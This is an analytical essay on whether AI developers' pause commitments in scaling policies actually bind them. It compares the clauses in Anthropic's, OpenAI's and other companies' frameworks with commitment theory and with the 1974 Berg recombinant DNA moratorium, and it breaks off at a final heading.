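# Do Pause Triggers Make AI Scaling Policies Different from Earlier Self-Regulation?

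## What is a pause trigger, and when does it bind the party that wrote it?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system whose abilities are at or near the best yet achieved. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most of them. A developer trains such a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called the weights, until it performs well. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, so developers worry about theft as well as misuse by their customers.

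Scaling usually means building the next model with more computing power, data and weights. Those who came up with scaling policies, including METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, meant something wider. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses the word for any increase in capability beyond what anyone had seen before, including gains from better tools, better prompting and further training of an existing model. By that definition, a company that cancels its largest training run but keeps improving its existing model is still scaling.

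A scaling policy, which some companies call a frontier safety framework, is a published document in which a developer links its models' dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have before training or release continues. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. One of METR's examples was a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need reliable ways to keep users from getting that help, and enough security to keep thieves from getting the model's weights. If it couldn't reliably keep users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If its security were inadequate, it would also have to lock up the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security improved enough.

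A pause trigger is a condition, written in advance, that obliges a named party to stop when the condition is met. Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature. By December 2025, twelve companies had policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted nine with conditions for halting release and eight with conditions for halting development. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, which found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta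 had also weakened or eliminated their pause commitments.

### The criticism and the reply

From the start, some critics saw these documents as a licence to carry on. Control AI, a campaign group formed in October 2023, argued in its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* that "ostensibly cautious" policies would leave companies free to scale without limits. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, thought the policies gave a rosy picture of the risks and let companies oversell and underdeliver. He wanted to rename them "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Miotti and Wasil (2023), both at Control AI, called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction in *Taking control*. These critics share the legitimization criticism, which is that a safety policy makes continued expansion look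 responsible without restraining it. This criticism would apply even to a policy full of sincere and useful precautions if none of them ever stopped the company from doing what it wanted to do next.

Defenders answered that a written duty to stop is itself the restraint. Hubinger (2023), who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, made the claim in the title of *RSPs are pauses done right*. METR argued that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on a conditional halt, because development stops if the dangerous capabilities appear and continues if they don't. Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the original idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that such policies make a pause more likely when safeguards can't be ready in time. He also wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, and METR agreed. These defenders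 all helped develop what they were defending, which is a reason to examine developers' conduct, though not to dismiss the defenders. Their argument works only if a developer that has written down a duty to stop does so even when it would rather continue.

### Four kinds of halt

Many halts have nothing to do with a trigger, though they can easily be mistaken for the result of one. A moratorium is a halt that someone declares for a period, or until some event, with no earlier rule requiring it. In 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists announced a moratorium in a letter asking colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments (splicing genes from one organism into another). The pauses on gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, were also broadly moratoriums.

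An ad hoc halt is looser still, because no written rule requires it. The head of a laboratory might suspend work simply because they dislike a test result. A shutdown order is at the other extreme. It is a regulator's legally enforceable instruction to stop operating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can issue one to the operator of a nuclear reactor. The reactor's licence also contains pause triggers, which are limits that the reactor must stay within.

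A pause trigger is distinctive because the company that writes it accepts a duty to stop before knowing whether the condition will ever be met, or how much stopping will hurt if it is. A company that stops because it seems sensible at the time deserves credit for its judgment, but it might have done the same without a policy.

### Promising while stopping is cheap

In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003), the political theorist Jon Elster describes the traditional account of precommitment as a calm decision that prevents impassioned ones later. The economist Thomas Schelling had examined everyday cases in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), focusing on decisions where a person's preferences at the moment of action differ from the ones they held beforehand. His traveller knows that the late film will be tempting, wants now not to watch it, and so asks for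 a hotel room without a television. Schelling would even have paid extra to have the set disconnected.

An AI developer writes its policy when no model is near the threshold, so stopping is a remote possibility and the promise earns goodwill straight away. By the time a model gets there, the company has bought the chips and told customers roughly when to expect the release, and a rival may be two months behind. The company then has to keep its promise when stopping has become much harder. Schelling's account of people in this predicament applies at least as well to a company, because he thought such people behave rather like small collectivities. The executives who face the threshold may not even be the ones who wrote the policy.

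The law offers little help with promises like this. "One may not contract with himself", in Schelling's phrase, because the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. A health farm can't hold a guest who asks to leave, even one who begged on arrival to be held. An army can hold a recruit because it has its own interest in the enlistment, but nobody has an interest in enforcing a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. A scaling policy that one company writes, interprets and may rewrite is close to that kind of vow. The public may care a lot whether the company keeps the policy, but the company doesn't need the public's consent to release itself from it.

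Elster set a stricter standard, which Verbeek restates in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007). An agent binds itself only if it does something now that removes at least one option it would otherwise have had later, and adds none. The act must also take less effort than behaving well later without it. Ulysses, tied to the mast, can't steer for the Sirens. A company that publishes a policy it can amend at will still has all its options, so it hasn't bound itself by this standard.

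Verbeek finds this too strict. He argues that a decision can itself be a reason to stick to it, so reopening it without new information is possible but unreasonable, especially for someone with reason to distrust their later judgement. He compares a man who must walk home past the bar where his friends are drinking with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls yucky but has noticed that older boys like them. The man should decide whether to go in before he reaches the bar, but the boy shouldn't commit himself yet, because by sixteen he will have changed for good reasons.

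Disputes over amended scaling policies are often about which of these two the company resembles. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, gives an account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more or less fits the boy, in which the company found design flaws and fixed them. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the document, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Outsiders can't easily tell growth from temptation, and Schelling had no neat solution. A smoker who has staked money on giving up may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. He has an excellent reason to back out, but people with bad reasons could also use any exit built for him. In his 1984 article *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling advised using bright lines and clear definitions, requiring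 notice before any relapse, and permitting no exceptions.

Elster came to doubt that there is much self-binding in politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits this change largely to his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors only try to bind other people. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, and he adds that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears.

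### What a price on breaking the promise does

Most real commitments leave every option available but attach a penalty to some of them. Let G be what a company gains by continuing rather than stopping once a model has reached the threshold, and R what it loses by breaking its promise to pause. A company acting only on self-interest continues whenever G is larger than R. If R is zero, the promise has no effect, because the company stops only when G is negative, and it would have stopped then anyway. The promise changes the company's decision only when 0 < G < R.

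R can come from several sources. Karnofsky says the original idea relied on embarrassment and didn't need ironclad commitments. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought that a company would have drawn scrutiny from the public, and possibly from regulators, if it had committed to pause and then released a model without adequate safeguards. A regulator with the power to fine or close a company can raise R much further. It can also lower G if the same rule covers the company's rivals, because a large part of G is the fear of falling behind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes competition working against pauses: a developer that stops alone loses ground and does little for overall safety, while each loosened commitment speeds up the race and encourages the next loosening.

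When a company judges for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, a high R gives it a reason to decide that the model hasn't. Karnofsky reports an "enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. The penalty for deciding that a model falls just short of the threshold is far smaller than R, the penalty for open breach. The commitment therefore binds the company only as strongly as the smallest penalty among its ways of avoiding a pause, and raising R increases the penalty only for open breach.

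### Six questions, and what counts as being bound

Halts as different as a letter from biologists and an order to a power company need the same questions put to them.

1. Who wrote the halt?
2. Who had to stop? After Seip's remark, nobody should assume that the answer is the author.
3. Who judged the condition? In most scaling policies the developer does.
4. What did stopping cost? A halt on work that nobody had planned costs nothing.
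5. Who could waive or amend the rule? METR's 2023 proposal let a developer keep scaling if its rivals' scaling was dangerous enough and it had tried everything else, but only if it told its staff, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. That is a waiver with a price on it, much like Schelling's notice before relapse.
6. What ended the halt? This is the exit condition. In Karnofsky's *We're not ready* (2023), a general pause on AI would end once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. A calendar date is far easier to check and has no connection with the danger.

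A halt *bound its author* if it stopped work that the author had under way or planned and would otherwise have continued. Whether the work would have continued is the hardest part to establish, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the halt. The best evidence is the company's budgets, booked computing time and announced release dates, along with what comparable organisations did in the same months.

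Larkfield, an invented developer, has a policy of pausing work on any model that could help people with only basic training in biology make a known pathogen. It will not resume training the model, or release it, until outside testers have tried and failed to steal the model's weights. Two years after Larkfield adopts the policy, a model meets that condition partway through training. Ten weeks of training remain, Larkfield has announced a launch date, and the security work will take four months. Stopping would cost $300 million. Larkfield estimates that openly defying the policy would cost $350 million in lost trust, amending it $80 million, and quietly reinterpreting it $20 million. Larkfield would stop if open defiance were the only alternative, but amending or reinterpreting the policy would cost less than stopping.

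If Larkfield suspends the run and postpones the launch until the testers have failed, the halt has bound Larkfield. The ten booked weeks and the public launch date are good evidence that it would otherwise have continued. If the run had been due to finish that Friday anyway, only the postponed launch would count.

Larkfield might instead postpone the launch but continue training, which companies like to call a pause. In that case, the policy has bound Larkfield on release but not on training, and any assessment should record both.

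Larkfield's safety committee could also re-examine the test and decide that the volunteers had too much laboratory experience to count as beginners. Training would then continue, so the halt would not have bound Larkfield. But the committee might be right, in which case the model never reached the threshold and the episode doesn't show whether the halt would bind. Because Larkfield judges its own results, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is right.

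The fourth course is to amend the policy, replacing the duty to stop with a duty to publish a risk assessment. The policy doesn't bind Larkfield in this case either, even if Larkfield is candid about its reasons. Williams and Freund, weighing Anthropic's real decision, preferred openly dropping the promise to keeping it and using an escape clause that would have rewarded the company for arguing that the added risk was small. They may well be right, but an honest amendment still doesn't halt training. If Larkfield suspends training for two weeks while its board debates the change, however, the policy has bound it for those two weeks.

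Larkfield might also see the threshold coming, double its security team, finish the work early and never have to stop. Karnofsky believes something like this happened at Anthropic, where the policy led the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That may matter more for safety than any pause. But Larkfield doesn't count as bound in this case, because it hasn't stopped anything, and an ordinary safety standard without a pause trigger can speed up work in the same way.

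## What did AI developers promise to stop, and under what conditions?

Larkfield's policy was two sentences long. Real scaling policies often run to about twenty pages, but the duty to stop usually takes up only a few lines. Between 2023 and 2025, developers changed those lines substantially, sometimes by openly rewriting them and sometimes in a footnote.

### Anthropic's first policy

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for a model's level of danger. It called these levels AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared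 with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

The weights of an ASL-3 model would be worth stealing even if the model were never released, so version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required containment measures, mostly for security, before training. Before Anthropic's staff or customers could use the model, the policy also required deployment measures, including a test in which experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Version 1.0 could therefore stop training, internal use and release.

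Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach the same ability without improved methods. It designed the tests to trigger a warning before a model became dangerous, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute. For example, if the warning threshold is 1 unit and the danger starts at 6, a model tested just below 1 would pass, but its next test would come just below 4, still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

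If a test indicated danger before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and find out whether the result was a false alarm. If it was, the company had to write new tests and amend the policy before resuming. Any amendment needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. If the danger was real, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

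Under these rules, Larkfield's committee would have had to publish an amendment to dismiss an alarm on the grounds that its volunteers were too experienced. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, which would have reduced G, the gain from carrying on. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

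### The 2023 argument over conditional pauses

Six months before Anthropic published its policy, the Future of Life Institute called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hubinger argued that people who wanted such a moratorium presumably had some idea of what should end it, and if so, they could campaign to get that condition into scaling policies. He also thought companies and governments would give up possible future benefits more readily than benefits they already had. He and METR were both attracted to a halt whose start and end conditions were written down in advance.

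Campos disputed that this was an advance. He compared scaling policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation first decides what probability it will tolerate for a harm of a given size. Anthropic's wording was vague by that standard. Its ASL-3 security had to make theft by non-state attackers "unlikely" and theft by states impossible "without significant expense", but Anthropic didn't specify a probability or a sum of money.

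Control AI and other pause advocates objected that a conditional pause lets development continue by default until a test shows danger. Such a pause therefore depends on the test detecting the danger. Anthropic admitted in its policy that nobody could yet establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. Its early alarm and regular testing were meant to make up for that, but they couldn't catch a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

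Anthropic acknowledged that it borrowed the idea of matching containment to danger from biology. But the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while Anthropic was writing rules for systems that nobody had built, a task it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". ASL-4 had no firm definition, and Anthropic promised only to write the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model. Hubinger was right that a halt with a stated exit condition differs from an open-ended moratorium, but Anthropic's exit condition was loose enough that the company could decide for itself when it had been met.

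### What Anthropic had changed by May 2025

Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy as version 2.0 in October 2024 and revised it twice in the spring of 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The rule had become stricter in one respect. If a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, Anthropic now had to make a positive case that the new model was well short of the threshold, or else treat it as having crossed the threshold.

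The rule was looser in other respects. Version 1.0 had specified the tests in advance, but Anthropic dropped them from version 2.0, saying that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. That's a reasonable complaint, but dropping the tests also meant that Anthropic no longer had to amend the policy publicly whenever it decided that a test had raised a false alarm. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would now decide whether a model was safely below the threshold. They had to share their decision with the board and the Trust before deploying the model.

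Anthropic also weakened one of its two original triggers. A model that could copy itself and survive without help would now lead to more testing and faster preparation, but wouldn't by itself require ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to write the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Over the same period it added two thresholds for AI research ability. The lower one was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

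Some changes followed minor breaches. Anthropic (2026) reports in its revision log that during the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It changed the testing interval to six months and removed the buffer from the policy. The three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the breaches, but both revisions loosened its commitments.

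The stopping clause became more complicated. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, and it expected to do so rarely. It would also pause training of any other model that was at least as capable, until it had ASL-3 security in place and had established that this was sufficient for that model.

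Anthropic could restart training once it had improved security, even if the safeguards against misuse weren't ready. It isn't clear whether interim security measures would have been enough. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic had also dropped its promise to plan its finances around a pause. In version 2.2, it promised to write procedures for a pause, rehearse them, and "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

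### OpenAI's Critical clause

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published as a beta in December 2023, set a simpler rule (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical, before and after adding safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Based on the ratings with safeguards, it would release only models rated Medium or below and continue developing only those rated High or below.

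Work that made a model safer could continue during a halt. OpenAI would resume work on the model's capabilities only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that doing so was safe. It described pausing as a last resort that might prove necessary.

OpenAI rewrote the rule in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which kept two levels, High and Critical, and three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High meant that a model significantly increased the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical meant that a model opened a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI set out essentially the same response to a Critical model in all three areas. It would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards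 and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

The clause is best read as requiring OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached the Critical threshold until the safeguards existed, while letting it continue its other research. On its own, the clause could cover all development at OpenAI, but the document's explanation of the Critical level requires safeguards during the development of "the covered system", meaning the model that has reached the threshold. OpenAI nowhere promised to stop training its other models, although a model that it forecast would reach Critical also needed extra safeguards. The clause doesn't specify whether staff could keep using the Critical model, though elsewhere OpenAI treats internal use as calling for stronger safeguards. OpenAI also didn't repeat its 2023 exemption for safety work, so read literally, the clause would have required it to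 stop that work too.

The word "specified" matters even more, because OpenAI can specify a safeguard by writing down what it must be, without building it. If a model reached Critical on a Monday and OpenAI published a standard for Critical safeguards that Friday, the duty to halt in this clause would end on Friday, even if nobody had installed any safeguards. OpenAI separately required a Critical model to have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so it couldn't properly restart just by publishing the standard. But OpenAI's own leadership judges whether the safeguards are good enough to meet that second requirement.

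OpenAI had not specified those safeguards in April 2025. An appendix lists required security practices and examples of protections against misuse and against models acting on their own, but all of them are for High, not Critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, pointed out the omission in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up Critical as "do not train further", which describes the halt but leaves out how easily OpenAI could end it. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. If it had specified the missing safeguards by then, the clause would never have caused a halt.

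That isn't necessarily a fault, since METR had always hoped that developers would get safeguards ready early enough to avoid having to stop. But a developer that commits in advance to particular safeguards sets a standard it might fail to meet, and in April 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet made such a commitment.

The definitions of Critical moved in both directions. In 2023 a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. By 2025 it was enough to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which is an easier threshold to reach. (In both versions a model could also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction.)

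OpenAI raised its threshold for AI research between 2023 and 2025. One example of meeting the 2023 threshold was a model that could find and confirm, by itself, a way to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The 2025 threshold required either a superhuman research scientist or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. If "several" meant three, the company would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the second criterion required it to stop.

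OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework and put autonomous replication on a list for further research, with no halt attached.

The decision-makers at OpenAI stayed much the same. A Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, whereas Anthropic needed its board's approval for any change.

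### Seoul, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made the broadest promise to stop when they signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them, so the value of the promise depended on the policies each company wrote afterward.

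Google DeepMind had published its *Frontier Safety Framework* a few days earlier. In it, the company defined "critical capability levels" and planned early-warning tests to flag a model before it reached one. If a model triggered a warning before the protections were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or take additional steps such as designing a more precise test, so it could continue without pausing. The February 2025 version required a company body to approve a written safety case before general release of a model that had reached one of these levels. The September 2025 version extended such reviews to some large-scale internal use.

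In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised not to release a model whose risk it rated High and to stop developing one it rated Critical. Meta would rate a model Critical only if it could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent by other means. If a rival's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own wasn't unique.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was mostly about release and use. One of its criteria for release was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. The company also wrote that it might temporarily shut down a system if it learned of an imminent and seriously harmful event. "Might" makes this a reminder that xAI has an off switch, with no duty to use it.

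| Policy | What stops | Threshold | Who decides | What ends the halt | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | Training, internal use and release | Major help with catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Anthropic; dismissing an alarm requires an amendment | Containment measures for training; deployment measures as well for use | Board, after consulting the Trust |
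| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Training of equally capable models; use or release without safeguards | Help with weapons for people with basic technical training; automation of an entry-level researcher's job | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 security for training; required safeguards or equivalent interim measures for use | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release at High; development at Critical | Levels in four areas | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Safeguards that lower the score to Medium for release, High for development | Leadership; board can reverse |
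| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release at High, plus large-scale internal use for cybersecurity; development at Critical | Levels in three areas | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | Sufficient safeguards; at Critical, OpenAI must also have specified the standard | Leadership; board can reverse |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development and release | Each company's own | Each company | Risks kept below the threshold | Each company, for its own thresholds |
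| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Development or release, unless it takes other steps | Early warning of a critical capability level | Google DeepMind | Suitable protections | Google DeepMind |
| Meta, February 2025 | Release at High; development at Critical | At Critical, uniquely enabling a catastrophe | Senior leadership | Measures that reduce the risk | Meta |

### When a rival goes first

Any of these companies might stop while a competitor continues. OpenAI addressed this possibility in 2025. If it could rigorously confirm that another developer had built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own requirements in that area. It would have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support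 that claim.

These conditions have some force, especially the public announcement, which gives critics something to respond to. But being "more protective" than a company with no safeguards could mean very little. The test of overall risk also gets easier to pass once a dangerous model is in circulation, because a second one may add little to the danger. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the allowance as applying when a rival "releases" such a system, although under the framework itself the rival only has to develop one.

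The clause lets OpenAI lower the standard for ending the halt on Critical models, but doesn't cancel the halt itself. The effect may be the same if inadequate safeguards were the only reason for the halt. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk already posed by other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This step is less public, because OpenAI did not commit to announcing it.

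Anthropic's position changed more sharply. In 2023 it ruled out measuring its models against other companies' models, because that could start a race to the bottom. By version 2.2 of its policy, it had added a footnote allowing it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't promise to stay safer than the rival. The policy's changelog doesn't list the footnote among the notable changes.

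Google DeepMind was even vaguer, writing in 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. All these allowances address the worry about stopping alone, but they also let developers out of the promise when it would be hardest to keep.

### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) used a method from design research to identify what the framework requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows. They concluded that it requests tests of only a small minority of known AI risks, encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

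The title goes too far as a description of the wording, because OpenAI does say that a High model "must" have sufficient safeguards before release. The appendix gives only examples of misuse safeguards, but it says OpenAI "will require" specific security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication for employees and regular outside audits.

The title is much more accurate about who makes the final decision. OpenAI's chief executive can make every final decision, "including accepting any residual risks", without the advisory group. Only the board can overrule those decisions, and the framework doesn't require it to. Leadership can also change the rules. So OpenAI's framework sets requirements but doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet them. Much the same is true of Anthropic's version 2.2, although it gives the board a stronger role. Almost any company that writes its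 own rules and judges its own compliance has the weakness that Coggins and colleagues found in OpenAI's framework.

### Where the texts stand now

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An appendix sets out further commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic removed the duty to pause in February 2026, and since April the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

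OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it designated a model as Critical for the first time in its *Path to Astra*. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

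## Did the scientists who signed the 1974 Berg letter stop their own experiments?

Like the AI developers, the eleven American scientists who signed the Berg letter in July 1974 set the terms of their own halt. They asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA and said they would do the same. This was a moratorium rather than a pause trigger, but we can test it the same way, by asking whether it stopped work that the signers would otherwise have done.

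A biologist makes recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA with one enzyme, which often leaves "sticky" ends that cling to one another, and sealing the joins with a second enzyme. To copy a gene, the biologist splices it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium such as *E. coli*. The bacterium copies the gene as it multiplies. Biologists call this cloning, and it worried some of them because *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

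### The experiment that Berg had already given up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to clone SV40 genes in *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that Pollack pointed out that SV40 made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and that Berg meant to put its genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut.

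Berg saw no real danger at first, according to the historian Doogab Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). He asked other scientists for their views anyway, and that autumn he told his group they would postpone putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*. Mertz had already decided she didn't want to do it. The group went on splicing SV40 to bacterial DNA in test tubes, and in 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to do this. When someone at a conference asked whether she had put the spliced DNA into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it instead.

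This was an ad hoc halt, and it is the best-documented case of a signer giving up work that he wanted to do. It may also have kept Mertz from being the first person to clone a gene. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), did that in 1973 using bacterial plasmids. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them without telling Berg, and they cloned DNA from a frog. Berg was upset that his group had lost its lead. Yi argues that suspending the tumour-virus work had inadvertently given Boyer and Cohen the chance to do it first.

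Berg's decision to stop did not keep other people from trying the experiment. Scientists began asking for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of them were planning the same kind of tumour-virus work that Berg had given up. He was "really shocked". A general halt on that work would require Berg to give up little more than he already had, and it would restrain people who had given up nothing.

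### What the letter asked for

At a conference in June 1973, Boyer described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Worried participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy asked Berg for help. Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

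The result was a one-page letter in *Science* on 26 July. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to "join with the members of this committee in voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins, when they weren't already. It also covered plasmids that combined resistance to several medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature. Type 2 was joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to a plasmid or to other viral DNA. The Type 2 deferral was stricter than Berg's 1971 halt because it covered the splicing itself as well as putting the product into bacteria.

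For a third class of experiments, the signers asked scientists only to weigh their plans carefully, not to stop. This class covered plans to join animal DNA to a plasmid or to the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The signers urged caution because many kinds of animal cell contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses.

The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signers didn't say who would decide when that had happened. In practice, the end date came from their recommendation to hold an international meeting early in 1975. James Watson, one of the signers, had suggested announcing the meeting, and Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) says he saw it as a way to limit the delay.

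Until then, each scientist had to judge whether an experiment fell within either of the two types. Ephraim Anderson, a British plasmid expert, took offence partly because *Nature* had dropped a word from its copy of the letter, which made Type 1 look like a ban on his long-standing research. He wrote in to say he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

### What the signers could keep doing

Seven of the eleven signers had been at the April meeting. The other four were Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, and the letter's footnotes cite cloning work by all of them. Boyer and Cohen had cloned the frog DNA with Morrow. Boyer, Davis and Hogness had unpublished results on fruit-fly DNA in *E. coli*. Both projects belonged to the third class, so these signers could continue that line of work after weighing it carefully.

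The boundary looked odd within a year, when a working group at the 1975 meeting put "shotgun" experiments, which use random fragments of an animal's entire DNA, in its highest class of hazard. The group was most suspicious of DNA from mammals. The letter's scope did make it much easier for the four cloners to sign, but that doesn't prove that the signers had drawn the boundary to spare their own research. Cancer viruses and drug-resistant bacteria were the obvious things to fear in 1974, and the April group had settled on its plan without the cloners present.

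### Was the moratorium "universally observed"?

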